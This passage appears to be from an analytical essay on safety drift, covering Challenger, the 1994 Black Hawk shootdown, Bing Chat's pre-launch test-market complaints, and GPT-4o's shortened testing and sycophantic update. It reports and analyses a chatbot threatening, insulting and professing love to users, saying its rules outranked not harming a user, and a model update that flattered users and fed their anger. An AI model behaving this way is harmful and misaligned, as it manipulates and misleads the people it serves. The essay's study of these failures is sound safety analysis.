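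Lund later said that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its staff tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position, at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

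Marshall's conduct afterward also looks bad. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and his superior telephoned Aldrich, who ranked above both of them in the launch chain of command. Mulloy told him that the booster recovery ships were having trouble in heavy seas, but did not mention the argument over the O-rings. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had received the information about temperature. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

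### Vaughan's reply

Vaughan chose to study the launch because she expected it to be an example of misconduct. She changed her mind when she compared the supposed rule violations with NASA's own procedures. To the commission, waiving a launch constraint sounded like ignoring it. Vaughan explains that at NASA a constraint meant that a problem needed extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the assessments of other shuttle parts, because a 1981 procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

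She also found that the commission's selection of witnesses was skewed. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. NASA did not always put the schedule first, either. It had already delayed Challenger's mission three times, and the engineers who objected that night had earlier obtained a two-month delay.

Vaughan then reconstructed the teleconference from the accounts of all 34 participants and found the same three elements. People at each site did not know what was happening at the others. Mulloy, for example, testified that he did not know what Thiokol's staff said during their private discussion. When Thiokol returned with its new recommendation, Marshall's senior manager on the call asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Vaughan's view, the disaster came from the participants' conformity to the rules and habits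 of their workplace.

Her defense is weaker on some points. NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and the commission found that this level apparently never learned of the one on the O-rings. Vaughan also plays down a July 1985 memo in which Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe", pointing out that this was a standard NASA category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which does not read like routine paperwork. He disliked her account for a different reason, telling her "You make us sound like puppets" when she sent him the manuscript.

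The temperature data give Vaughan better support. That night, the participants compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the flights without damage and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. These figures match the record for field joints, the type that failed. If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison. Nobody had worked out how great the danger was, so it is hard to argue that managers weighed it and accepted it.

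The engineers' proposed limit shows how far the standard had moved. They chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, even though that flight had produced the worst field-joint leakage they had seen. Marshall could answer that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. A limit based on the design might have been harder to dismiss. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only from 40°F to 90°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this reading absurd, because a mass of fuel that large would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold.

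*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's view that managers had known, or "should have known", that the joints were hazardous. The two possibilities call for different explanations. Normalization of deviance is a good explanation for the years from 1981 to 1985, when engineers and managers agreed on each flight and recorded their reasons. It explains the final night less well, because experienced engineers recognized the danger and managers overruled them. "Gambling with lives" overstates the case, since there is no good evidence that those managers expected to lose the shuttle. But they knew their specialists were worried, and they let the launch go ahead because the specialists could not prove a disaster would happen. Years of accepted damage had made that demand for proof seem reasonable, and customer pressure made it hard to resist.

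### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, investigators called for NASA to match its goals to its resources, and the agency took steps to do so. But by the time Vaughan was writing her 1996 book, budget pressure had returned and few of the leaders who had lived through the accident were still in charge. She ended the book by warning that replacing individuals would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures.

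On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. NASA had come to treat foam strikes as normal, much as it had with O-ring damage before the Challenger launch. The board that investigated the accident reported in August that NASA's organizational system had failed, as it had with Challenger. It traced the failure to decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders. Those decisions had affected the shuttle program's structure, culture and safety system, which in turn affected the judgments of the people running the flights.

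The Columbia board's report is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than an independent review would be. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The Columbia accident is still important evidence against blaming Challenger on a few individuals at Marshall and Thiokol, since a different part failed 17 years later under different managers. It does not settle whether those individuals drifted into accepting the risk or knowingly gambled, because the same budget and schedule pressures could lead a new group of managers to do either.

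## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and Snook's practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and a radar plane was assigned to monitor air traffic. No senior officer in Iraq appears to have accepted the danger to the helicopters, whereas NASA's managers had formally accepted the risk to Challenger.

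Snook was a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior who had himself survived friendly fire. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he attributes the shootdown to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure."

### The shootdown

The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Kurds in Iraq after the Gulf War. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone in the north. Each day, fighters were supposed to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before any other coalition aircraft entered. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar plane that flew over Turkey, directed traffic.

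Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, reconstructed the morning of the shootdown. The helicopters entered the zone, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, near the border. They then took off for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. About an hour after the helicopters entered the zone, the F-15s arrived to begin the sweep. Mountains then hid the helicopters from the AWACS, and their symbol disappeared from its screens.

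Two minutes later, the lead F-15 pilot reported a low, slow radar contact, and a controller replied that he had no contact there. The pilot's equipment then sent electronic queries, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. One type of query got no valid answer, and another got a friendly answer for about a second and then nothing. When the pilot reported the contact again, a controller said he saw it too, but did not suggest it might be friendly.

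The pilot flew past the helicopters to identify them and mistook them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. The Army had taken his training pictures from the ground, and none showed the extra fuel tanks that these Black Hawks were carrying. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "tally two", and later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then fired a missile.

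The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US General Accounting Office (GAO) for Congress. An Air Force official told GAO investigators that more than 130 separate mistakes had contributed to the shootdown.

### Local adjustments

The helicopters stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft heading to the zone, so they could not hear the fighters talking to the AWACS. The operation's commander testified that his staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. Standing orders required F-15 pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when they spoke to several other types of aircraft that lacked it, but Black Hawks were not on the list. Helicopter pilots, who got new radios only after the accident, testified that they had complained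 in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters.

Coalition aircraft also used one identification code outside the zone and another inside it. The Black Hawk crews did not know this and kept using the outside code. The head of the Air Force's investigation said this was why the fighters got no response from the helicopters. GAO found that he was mistaken, because the F-15s should have received a response anyway if the pilots used their equipment as they said. Nobody has fully explained why they did not.

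The Army changed its helicopter flights from day to day, so the daily flight schedule listed "as required" instead of their times. More detailed plans came too late for the next day's schedule, and a 1991 reorganization had removed the officer who coordinated the Army and the Air Force. The head of an F-16 squadron obtained the helicopter schedule himself because his pilots sometimes flew low, but the head of the F-15 squadron did not, because his pilots flew high. Because the helicopters went to Zakhu so often, commanders had also let them enter the zone before the morning sweep, but had not told the fighter pilots.

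That left the AWACS crew to warn the fighters. Normally, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and passed them to a second controller when they entered. The crews did not do this with helicopters, which usually stayed close to the border and soon left. On April 14, the first controller was still responsible for the Black Hawks and thought they were near the border. The helicopter pilots had told him they were going to "Lima", but he did not know that this stood for Irbil and did not look it up.

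The pressure behind these adjustments came from shrinking defense budgets and a growing number of operations, not from commercial demands. Leveson and colleagues describe overworked crews with little training. The AWACS crew was on its first day together. It had completed one of the two required simulator sessions, and that session's list of friendly aircraft left out the Black Hawks.

### Snook's four-part scheme

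Snook's theory combines two distinctions. People may follow the rules or do what the task in front of them seems to need. Their units may depend closely on one another (tight coupling) or work mostly apart (loose coupling). *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains how an organization moves through the four combinations.

| | People follow the rules | People follow the task |
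|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | 1. Design (stable) | 4. Failure (unstable) |
| **Loose coupling** | 2. Strict rules in daily work (unstable) | 3. Local practice (stable) |

1. Planners design the system for the worst case. They write detailed rules that fit together, so that each unit can rely on what the others will do. In Iraq, the rules for opening fire were deliberately cautious, to give commanders time to stop a mistake.

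2. People start work and find that the worst case rarely comes. The rules cost time and seem to do nothing. Passing a helicopter from one controller to another and back again is a lot of work for a flight that only crosses the border briefly.

3. Each unit adopts a way of working that suits its own job. This is stable because the units seldom need one another, and every uneventful day confirms that the new way works. Newcomers then learn it as the normal way. Commanders in Iraq even put experienced staff aboard with each new AWACS crew to show them how things were really done. On April 14, one of these experts was taking a break and the other was napping.

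4. A rare event makes the units depend on one another again. Each unit now acts on its own local practice but assumes that the others are following the written rules, because those rules are all it knows about how they work.

The F-15 pilots assumed that no friendly aircraft would enter before their sweep. The senior officer aboard the AWACS heard them pursuing the contact but expected them to ask him before firing, as the rules required. He testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly. Both assumptions would have been correct if everyone had followed the written rules.

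Bisbey writes that after a failure, organizations tend to add more rules, which widens the gap between procedure and daily work and starts the cycle again. The military's response partly fits this pattern. One Air Force team made about 140 recommendations in 1994, and a team that assessed the operation in October 1995 made another 166. Other fixes did not require crews to follow more rules. For example, the Army painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades so that pilots could recognize them from above.

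### What practical drift adds

Practical drift, unlike normalization of deviance, can happen without anyone seeing a warning sign and accepting it. Senior officers in Iraq did approve some of the adjustments as conveniences or safety measures, but nobody considered their combined effect.

The danger came from the mismatch between the adjustments. The helicopters could have safely entered before the sweep if the fighter pilots had known about it. They could have safely stayed with the first controller if he had known where they were and warned the fighters. An inspector who visited only one unit could have correctly judged its practice sensible.

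Small departures from procedure add up. Suppose four units each follow 90 percent of their shared procedures, and a joint operation relies on one procedure from each. If the departures are unrelated, all four procedures will be followed in about 66 percent of operations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Each unit would report 90 percent compliance, but in about a third of joint operations at least one unit would do something the others did not expect.

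Snook's theory overlaps with Rasmussen's earlier one, both on the pull toward easier work and on the way one person's safety depends on what others do. Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004), in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, compared their own analysis of the accident with Snook's. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, called Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" and complained that Snook had used Rasmussen's idea of migration toward the boundary without credit. Snook's theory adds a reason why the units fail to notice the problem. Loose coupling keeps them apart for long periods, so they have few chances to find out that the written rules no longer describe one another's work.

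### The reanalysis by Leveson and colleagues

Leveson's method treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organization, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has limits that it must enforce on the level below. At the aircraft level, the limit was that nobody may fire at friendly aircraft. Commanders had to check, among other things, that local adaptations had not moved operations beyond what was safe. The investigator then asks why each level failed to enforce its limits.

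Leveson and colleagues disagree with Snook about the two AWACS controllers. Snook argued that a broken computer terminal disrupted communication between them, so the second controller never learned of the helicopters. Leveson and colleagues point out that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side as usual. Their explanation is more convincing and supports practical drift better than Snook's own, because it attributes the failure to routine practice rather than a chance breakdown.

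They also found that nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone, so the crews had adapted the one for other aircraft as best they could. The helicopter crews used the wrong code because they did not know there was a second one, not as a shortcut. Practical drift therefore explains only part of the failure, because in other parts the procedure was missing or had never reached the people who needed it.

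The F-15 pilots' haste is harder to explain. Snook attributed it to reflexes drilled into fighter pilots and to a rare chance of combat in peacetime. Leveson and her colleagues doubt that anyone can know, because the pilots were under investigation for negligent homicide and their accounts changed within a week. GAO found evidence of poor discipline. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had ignored repeated instructions from the officer aboard the AWACS to break off another pursuit. The operation's director then told the F-15 squadron's representative that the officer aboard the AWACS had final authority. The rules also required pilots to report any pursuit of an unidentified aircraft to that officer, but they did not do so on April 14.

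A legal adviser to the Air Force's investigation suggested that such reports may not have been common practice, which would be an example of practical drift. But the reminder was only days old, and officials said fighter crews knew about it. Snook concluded that everyone had behaved just as theory would predict, but this fits the AWACS crew better than it fits the pilots.

Snook also called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization." Leveson and her colleagues attributed it to the absence of controls that commanders could have put in place. They thought three years of local adaptation had made up for poor coordination from above and hidden how serious the problem was. Their argument is better on this point, because anyone who looked at several units together could have seen the adjustments.

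### Comparing procedure with practice

The theory suggests that drift can be found without waiting for an accident, by comparing the written procedure with what people do on an ordinary day. This works as well for a programmer who is supposed to review a coding agent's changes as for a helicopter crew. Bob Baron, an aviation safety consultant, describes an airline whose staff did not use its procedures for handing work over safely between shifts. The airline tried to return to them immediately after an accident. Someone could have found the gap earlier by watching a shift change.

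Informal checks can miss a problem when they cover only part of an operation. The commander in Iraq regularly flew as a passenger on the helicopters and thought that the AWACS was tracking them well. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopter schedule at that squadron's briefings, so he assumed every squadron had it. The F-15 squadron did not, because the F-16 squadron had arranged to get the schedule on its own. He had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff but had not received one.

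Some departures from procedure are improvements. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide to the idea, cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that such changes are normally "a drift to success" as people learn to handle uncertainty. The F-16 squadron leader's initiative made his own pilots' flights safer. Bisbey found that all the evidence on practical drift had come from looking back after accidents, which leaves out departures that turned out well.

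An observer who finds a gap between a written rule and actual practice therefore has to ask who else relies on the rule. If nobody does, the organization can change the rule to match the practice. Otherwise, it has to restore the old practice or tell the units that rely on the rule what has changed. In Iraq, an observer would have had to ask the F-15 pilots whom they expected to meet during the sweep, and then ask the helicopter crews when they usually took off.

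## Bing Chat, 2022–2023: complaints in test markets before the launch

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were publishing the chatbot's replies, some of which contained threats, insults and declarations of love. A user in India had complained of similar replies eleven weeks before the launch, on a forum that Microsoft ran.

### From the first tests to the conversation limits

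Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its products. The chatbot's code name was Sydney. Microsoft began testing it in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", according to company spokesperson Caitlin Roulston. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) dates the first public tests inside Bing to 2021. Indonesia was the other main test market.

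On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, its reply included the words "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another line from the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed that the replies are authentic, but they closely resemble replies that other people published the following February.

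Semafor reported that a second forum user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The support agent who replied was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, a week after Gupta's complaint, and it soon had more than 100 million users. Complaints about Sydney continued. Futurism found a December 5 post in which a user told Sydney that Elon Musk now owned Twitter, and the reply accused the user of spreading disinformation.

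Microsoft opened the new Bing in February as a limited preview for people who signed up, and planned to extend it to millions within weeks (Fortune, 2023). In its best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. When Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, its answer included "my rules are more important than not harming you".

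On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to a tone "that we did not intend". Microsoft was already raising the limit when it brought the chatbot to phones on February 22, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and it eventually allowed 30 exchanges per conversation.

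### What Microsoft said it knew

Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Readers of a newsletter by the AI researcher Gary Marcus copied out the rest of his comments, in which he called the problem "a genuine surprise" and wrote that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). Semafor reported that he later acknowledged the team had apparently missed some cases.

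His first statement was wrong, since the forum thread was almost three months old, but he could still have believed it. Suppose a test market produces 100,000 conversations, one in 500 of them turns hostile, and one in 100 of the affected users writes to the forum. The 200 hostile conversations then lead to only two posts, which are easy to miss among posts about everything else in Bing. These numbers are invented, but a company that waits for complaints can badly underestimate a problem in this way. After the launch, many more people used the chatbot, including some journalists.

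Besides receiving complaints, Microsoft had the chatbot tested. In an account of its safety policies for a UK government summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that experts had attacked the chatbot in numerous rounds of testing before the preview, and that other testers had looked extensively for problems in ordinary use. Perhaps few of these testers held very long conversations. The document lists the limit on exchanges as a safeguard, but Microsoft imposed it, at five exchanges, only after the hostile replies became news.

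Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for testing a chatbot on a small group of the public first, but Microsoft had already done so in India, where at least one user had apparently found the problem.

Scott and his colleagues also had a general warning from 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than a day, after it began posting racist and sexist messages. Scott said in February 2023 that Tay had spurred the company to work on preventing similar mistakes.

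### OpenAI's advice to go slower

In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing its technology into Bing (summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). The chatbot used an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and OpenAI wanted to train the model further. OpenAI told Microsoft that reducing the inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time, but Microsoft went ahead with the integration.

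The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, speaking after the warning had proved correct. OpenAI also had reason to appear the more careful partner, because the two companies were selling to some of the same customers. According to the same report, OpenAI had itself caused concern at Microsoft a few months earlier by giving the company only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing, and some employees feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

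If the account is accurate, OpenAI thought the chatbot mainly lacked model-level alignment. GPT-4 had finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about six months improving it with human feedback before its own release in March 2023. One commenter on a forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, guessed that Microsoft had taken the August version and adjusted it separately, because Bing's repetitive replies resembled those of a model with little training from human feedback. Nobody has confirmed this. Either way, Bing Chat is a poor example of safety falling while the released model behaves well, because the model behaved badly. Commercial pressure may have made the model less safe by cutting short the work of aligning it.

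### Which model ran in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, and that a model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed review before its "first release or downstream deployment". It said the board had reviewed GPT-4 but did not say when.

Whether GPT-4 reached the public before that review has been disputed since 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024) discussed his claim.

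The New Yorker returned to the matter in April 2026, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. An employee asked Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time.

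The Indian news outlet Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the test in 2022 and says OpenAI advised against it. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw had told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft reversed this after the New Yorker article and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

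Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* noted that the jury ruled against Musk because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

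These accounts make an unreviewed release of GPT-4 in India likely, but they do not establish which model produced the replies that Gupta posted. Roulston's statement about "earlier models" described tests that began in 2020, and it would still be true if Microsoft had switched to GPT-4 two years later. The complaint came three months after GPT-4 finished its initial training, and the replies resemble Bing's from February. Both facts are consistent with GPT-4, but an older chatbot can also produce rude replies. The New Yorker's phrase "an early version of ChatGPT" adds to the confusion, because ChatGPT originally ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

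Which model Gupta was using affects how serious the missed complaint was. If it was an older model, Microsoft could reasonably have expected its replacement to behave differently. If it was GPT-4, the forum thread showed how the product Microsoft was about to launch could behave.

### The four questions

The clearest earlier limit was the safety board's review. The companies have not published the thresholds that triggered a review, so outsiders cannot check whether the Indian test required one. The test is hard to distinguish from a "downstream deployment" because members of the public used it, though Microsoft might have considered it too small to count as a release. No comparable limit is known for hostile replies, such as a rate above which Microsoft would have postponed the launch.

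The pressure came mainly from competition. Google dominated search and Bing had trailed it for years, while ChatGPT was attracting users faster than any earlier application. Engadget reported that Bing's traffic rose by 15 percent after the launch and that people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in a week. ChatGPT may have made the launch more urgent, but it cannot have been the original reason for the project, because Microsoft had begun exploring the new model for Bing in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Ribas told the Associated Press that there had not been enough time to erase the name Sydney from the system before the launch. He was explaining why the old name kept appearing, so his remark is evidence of haste but not of shortened safety tests.

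There is little sign that practice before the launch changed step by step, with each step judged against the last. Microsoft did widen access in stages, from test markets to a limited preview and then to a larger public. It could have required positive evidence of safety before each new stage, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. To do so, it would have had to search the Indian feedback for problems rather than just note that few had come to its attention.

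After the launch, Microsoft raised the limit on exchanges in steps, from five to 30. This may have been a response to a better product rather than drift, because five was an emergency setting that many users said made the chatbot useless, and Microsoft was using their feedback to improve its replies. In February 2024, users again obtained threatening replies from the chatbot, by then called Copilot. Microsoft attributed these to deliberate attempts to get around its filters. An investigator would need to know what Microsoft tested before each increase to tell whether the increases reflected learning or an erosion of caution.

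The forum complaint reached a support agent who did not recognize the product. OpenAI's advice reached Microsoft, but the published accounts do not name the recipients. Some OpenAI employees knew about the Indian release before at least one board member did.

### Three readings

The first reading is that the warning never reached the decision-makers. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it fits the forum complaint well. The support agent did not know about the chatbot, Parakhin's team missed the complaint, and the thread got attention only when an outsider, Ben Schmidt of the data firm Nomic, pointed it out. The reading explains the launch as a whole much less well, because OpenAI had given Microsoft a similar warning directly. It also fits poorly with the New Yorker's account of OpenAI's board, because if Altman knew about the missed review and chose not to mention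 it, the secrecy was personal rather than structural.

Alternatively, Microsoft may have seen the hostile replies and come to accept them as normal. Some executives did describe public testing as an ordinary part of development. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." But no record has come to light that Microsoft formally accepted the danger, as NASA did with the O-rings. Microsoft also imposed a strict limit ten days after the launch, which suggests it did not consider the problem normal. Hilton's remark is better evidence of normalization, but it concerns the skipped review at OpenAI rather than the chatbot's behavior, and one ignored breach does not show that people had become used to breaches.

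The best supported explanation for the February launch is that Microsoft was behind its rival and rushed. This explains why Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice, and it is compatible with the lost complaint, since a hurried team has less time to read old feedback. If the people who made the decision understood the advice, the launch was closer to a calculated risk than to drift. It was not necessarily reckless, because Microsoft began with a limited preview, the known harm was mostly disturbing conversations, and the company could restrict the chatbot quickly. Skipping the board's review in India is harder to justify, because a review is meant to find out whether a new model's risks are that mild.

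Internal records could separate these readings.

| Reading | Records that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The warning never reached the deciders | Feedback reports from India that left out the hostile replies; no sign that executives received OpenAI's advice | A confused support agent, and Parakhin's admission that his team missed cases |
| Microsoft accepted the warning as normal | An assessment before launch that described hostile replies and classed them as tolerable | Nothing comparable |
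| Microsoft rushed the launch | A launch date moved forward after ChatGPT, tests cut to meet it, or a discussion that set OpenAI's advice against the cost of delay | The Journal's account and Ribas's remark about lack of time |

The most useful fact would be the date Microsoft first ran GPT-4 in India. Investigators could compare it with the forum posts and the safety board's calendar.

### Why one launch is weak evidence of drift

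To detect drift, an investigator needs to compare several decisions of the same kind, as Vaughan could with NASA's flights. For Bing Chat, the public record contains one launch and probably one missed review. A single lapse could easily happen without any decline in discipline. If a company always has a one-in-ten chance of skipping the review required for each release, the chance that it skips at least one review over five releases is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

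If anything, Microsoft's known history before Bing Chat is evidence against drift. After Tay, the company adopted principles for responsible AI, set up a team to attack its own systems and helped to create the safety board. Pressure in 2022 may have overcome these counter-gradients once without gradually weakening them. Bing Chat is also famous because it went wrong in public, which makes it a poor sample of how the company usually works. Evidence of drift would have to come from a run of releases, such as OpenAI's later ones, for which there are reports of how long the company tested each model.

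## GPT-4o, 2024–2026: shorter tests and looser rules

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model handled text, images and audio, and was added to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by April 2025. In the model's first year, OpenAI gave it five major updates and rewrote the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. Outsiders can therefore compare several decisions about one product, which they could not do with Bing Chat.

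### One week of testing in May 2024

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week. Edelson PC, a law firm suing OpenAI, gives a longer account in its *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025. The firm represents the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. According to the firm, this cut months of planned evaluation to one week, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways people could misuse it.

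One OpenAI employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." According to the complaint, the preparedness team later conceded that testing had been "squeezed." Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

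In its formal answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI defended the launch by stating that the model had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. That could be true even if the employees are right. A model can pass narrow tests in a week, so passing them does not show whether a week was long enough.

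### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had about six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The report placed GPT-4o's short test within a trend toward less testing time. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the short deadline applied to both staff and outside groups, and that some evaluators had less than a week.

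The sources blamed competition from Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. One person involved in testing o3 told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

The figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 with human feedback during those six months, so not all of that time went to testing. GPT-4o and o3 followed models that the company had already studied, which is a reasonable ground for testing them less. The series also leaves out the versions in between, such as GPT-4 Turbo.

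OpenAI's main defense was that automated tests now cover more in less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a day of testing in 2025 probably covered more than a day in 2022.

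But automated tests are better at checking for known dangers than at finding new ones. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that, according to one of the newspaper's sources, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. Finding them within a week would have required working more than eight times as fast. If testers spent most of the two months working out what to try, faster software would not have saved much of that time.

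Two other complaints concerned what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to specialized tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model on biological data to see whether it could help someone make a weapon. These tests need custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. Testers also often worked on a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that OpenAI continued to train. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released.

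The specialized tests are better evidence of drift than the testing times because OpenAI had promised the tests, which provides a standard to compare with. Nobody had promised six months of testing. The biggest known cut in testing time, from six months for GPT-4 to a week for GPT-4o, also looks more like one decision with a known cause than a series of small steps. The next cut, to a few days for o3, fits the idea of drift better, because a few days was alarming compared with GPT-4's six months but close to normal after GPT-4o's week. The testers who talked to reporters were comparing o3 with GPT-4. OpenAI has not said which comparison its managers made, and they did not have to make either because there was no written minimum, such as some people proposed in 2026.

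Public evidence from after April 2025 is mostly about the content of OpenAI's tests, with little on how long they take, but the company is still accused of haste. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that it rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

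### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after the Financial Times article, an update to GPT-4o tested OpenAI's defense of automated testing in practice. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew the update, published a short explanation in the following days, and published a much fuller one on May 2, 2025.

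The fault arose during reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and compliance with the company's rules. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

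A small shift in weight from the primary signal to user feedback can make a flattering reply outscore a frank one, even if nobody decides that flattery is acceptable. In an invented example, the frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while the flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 80 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

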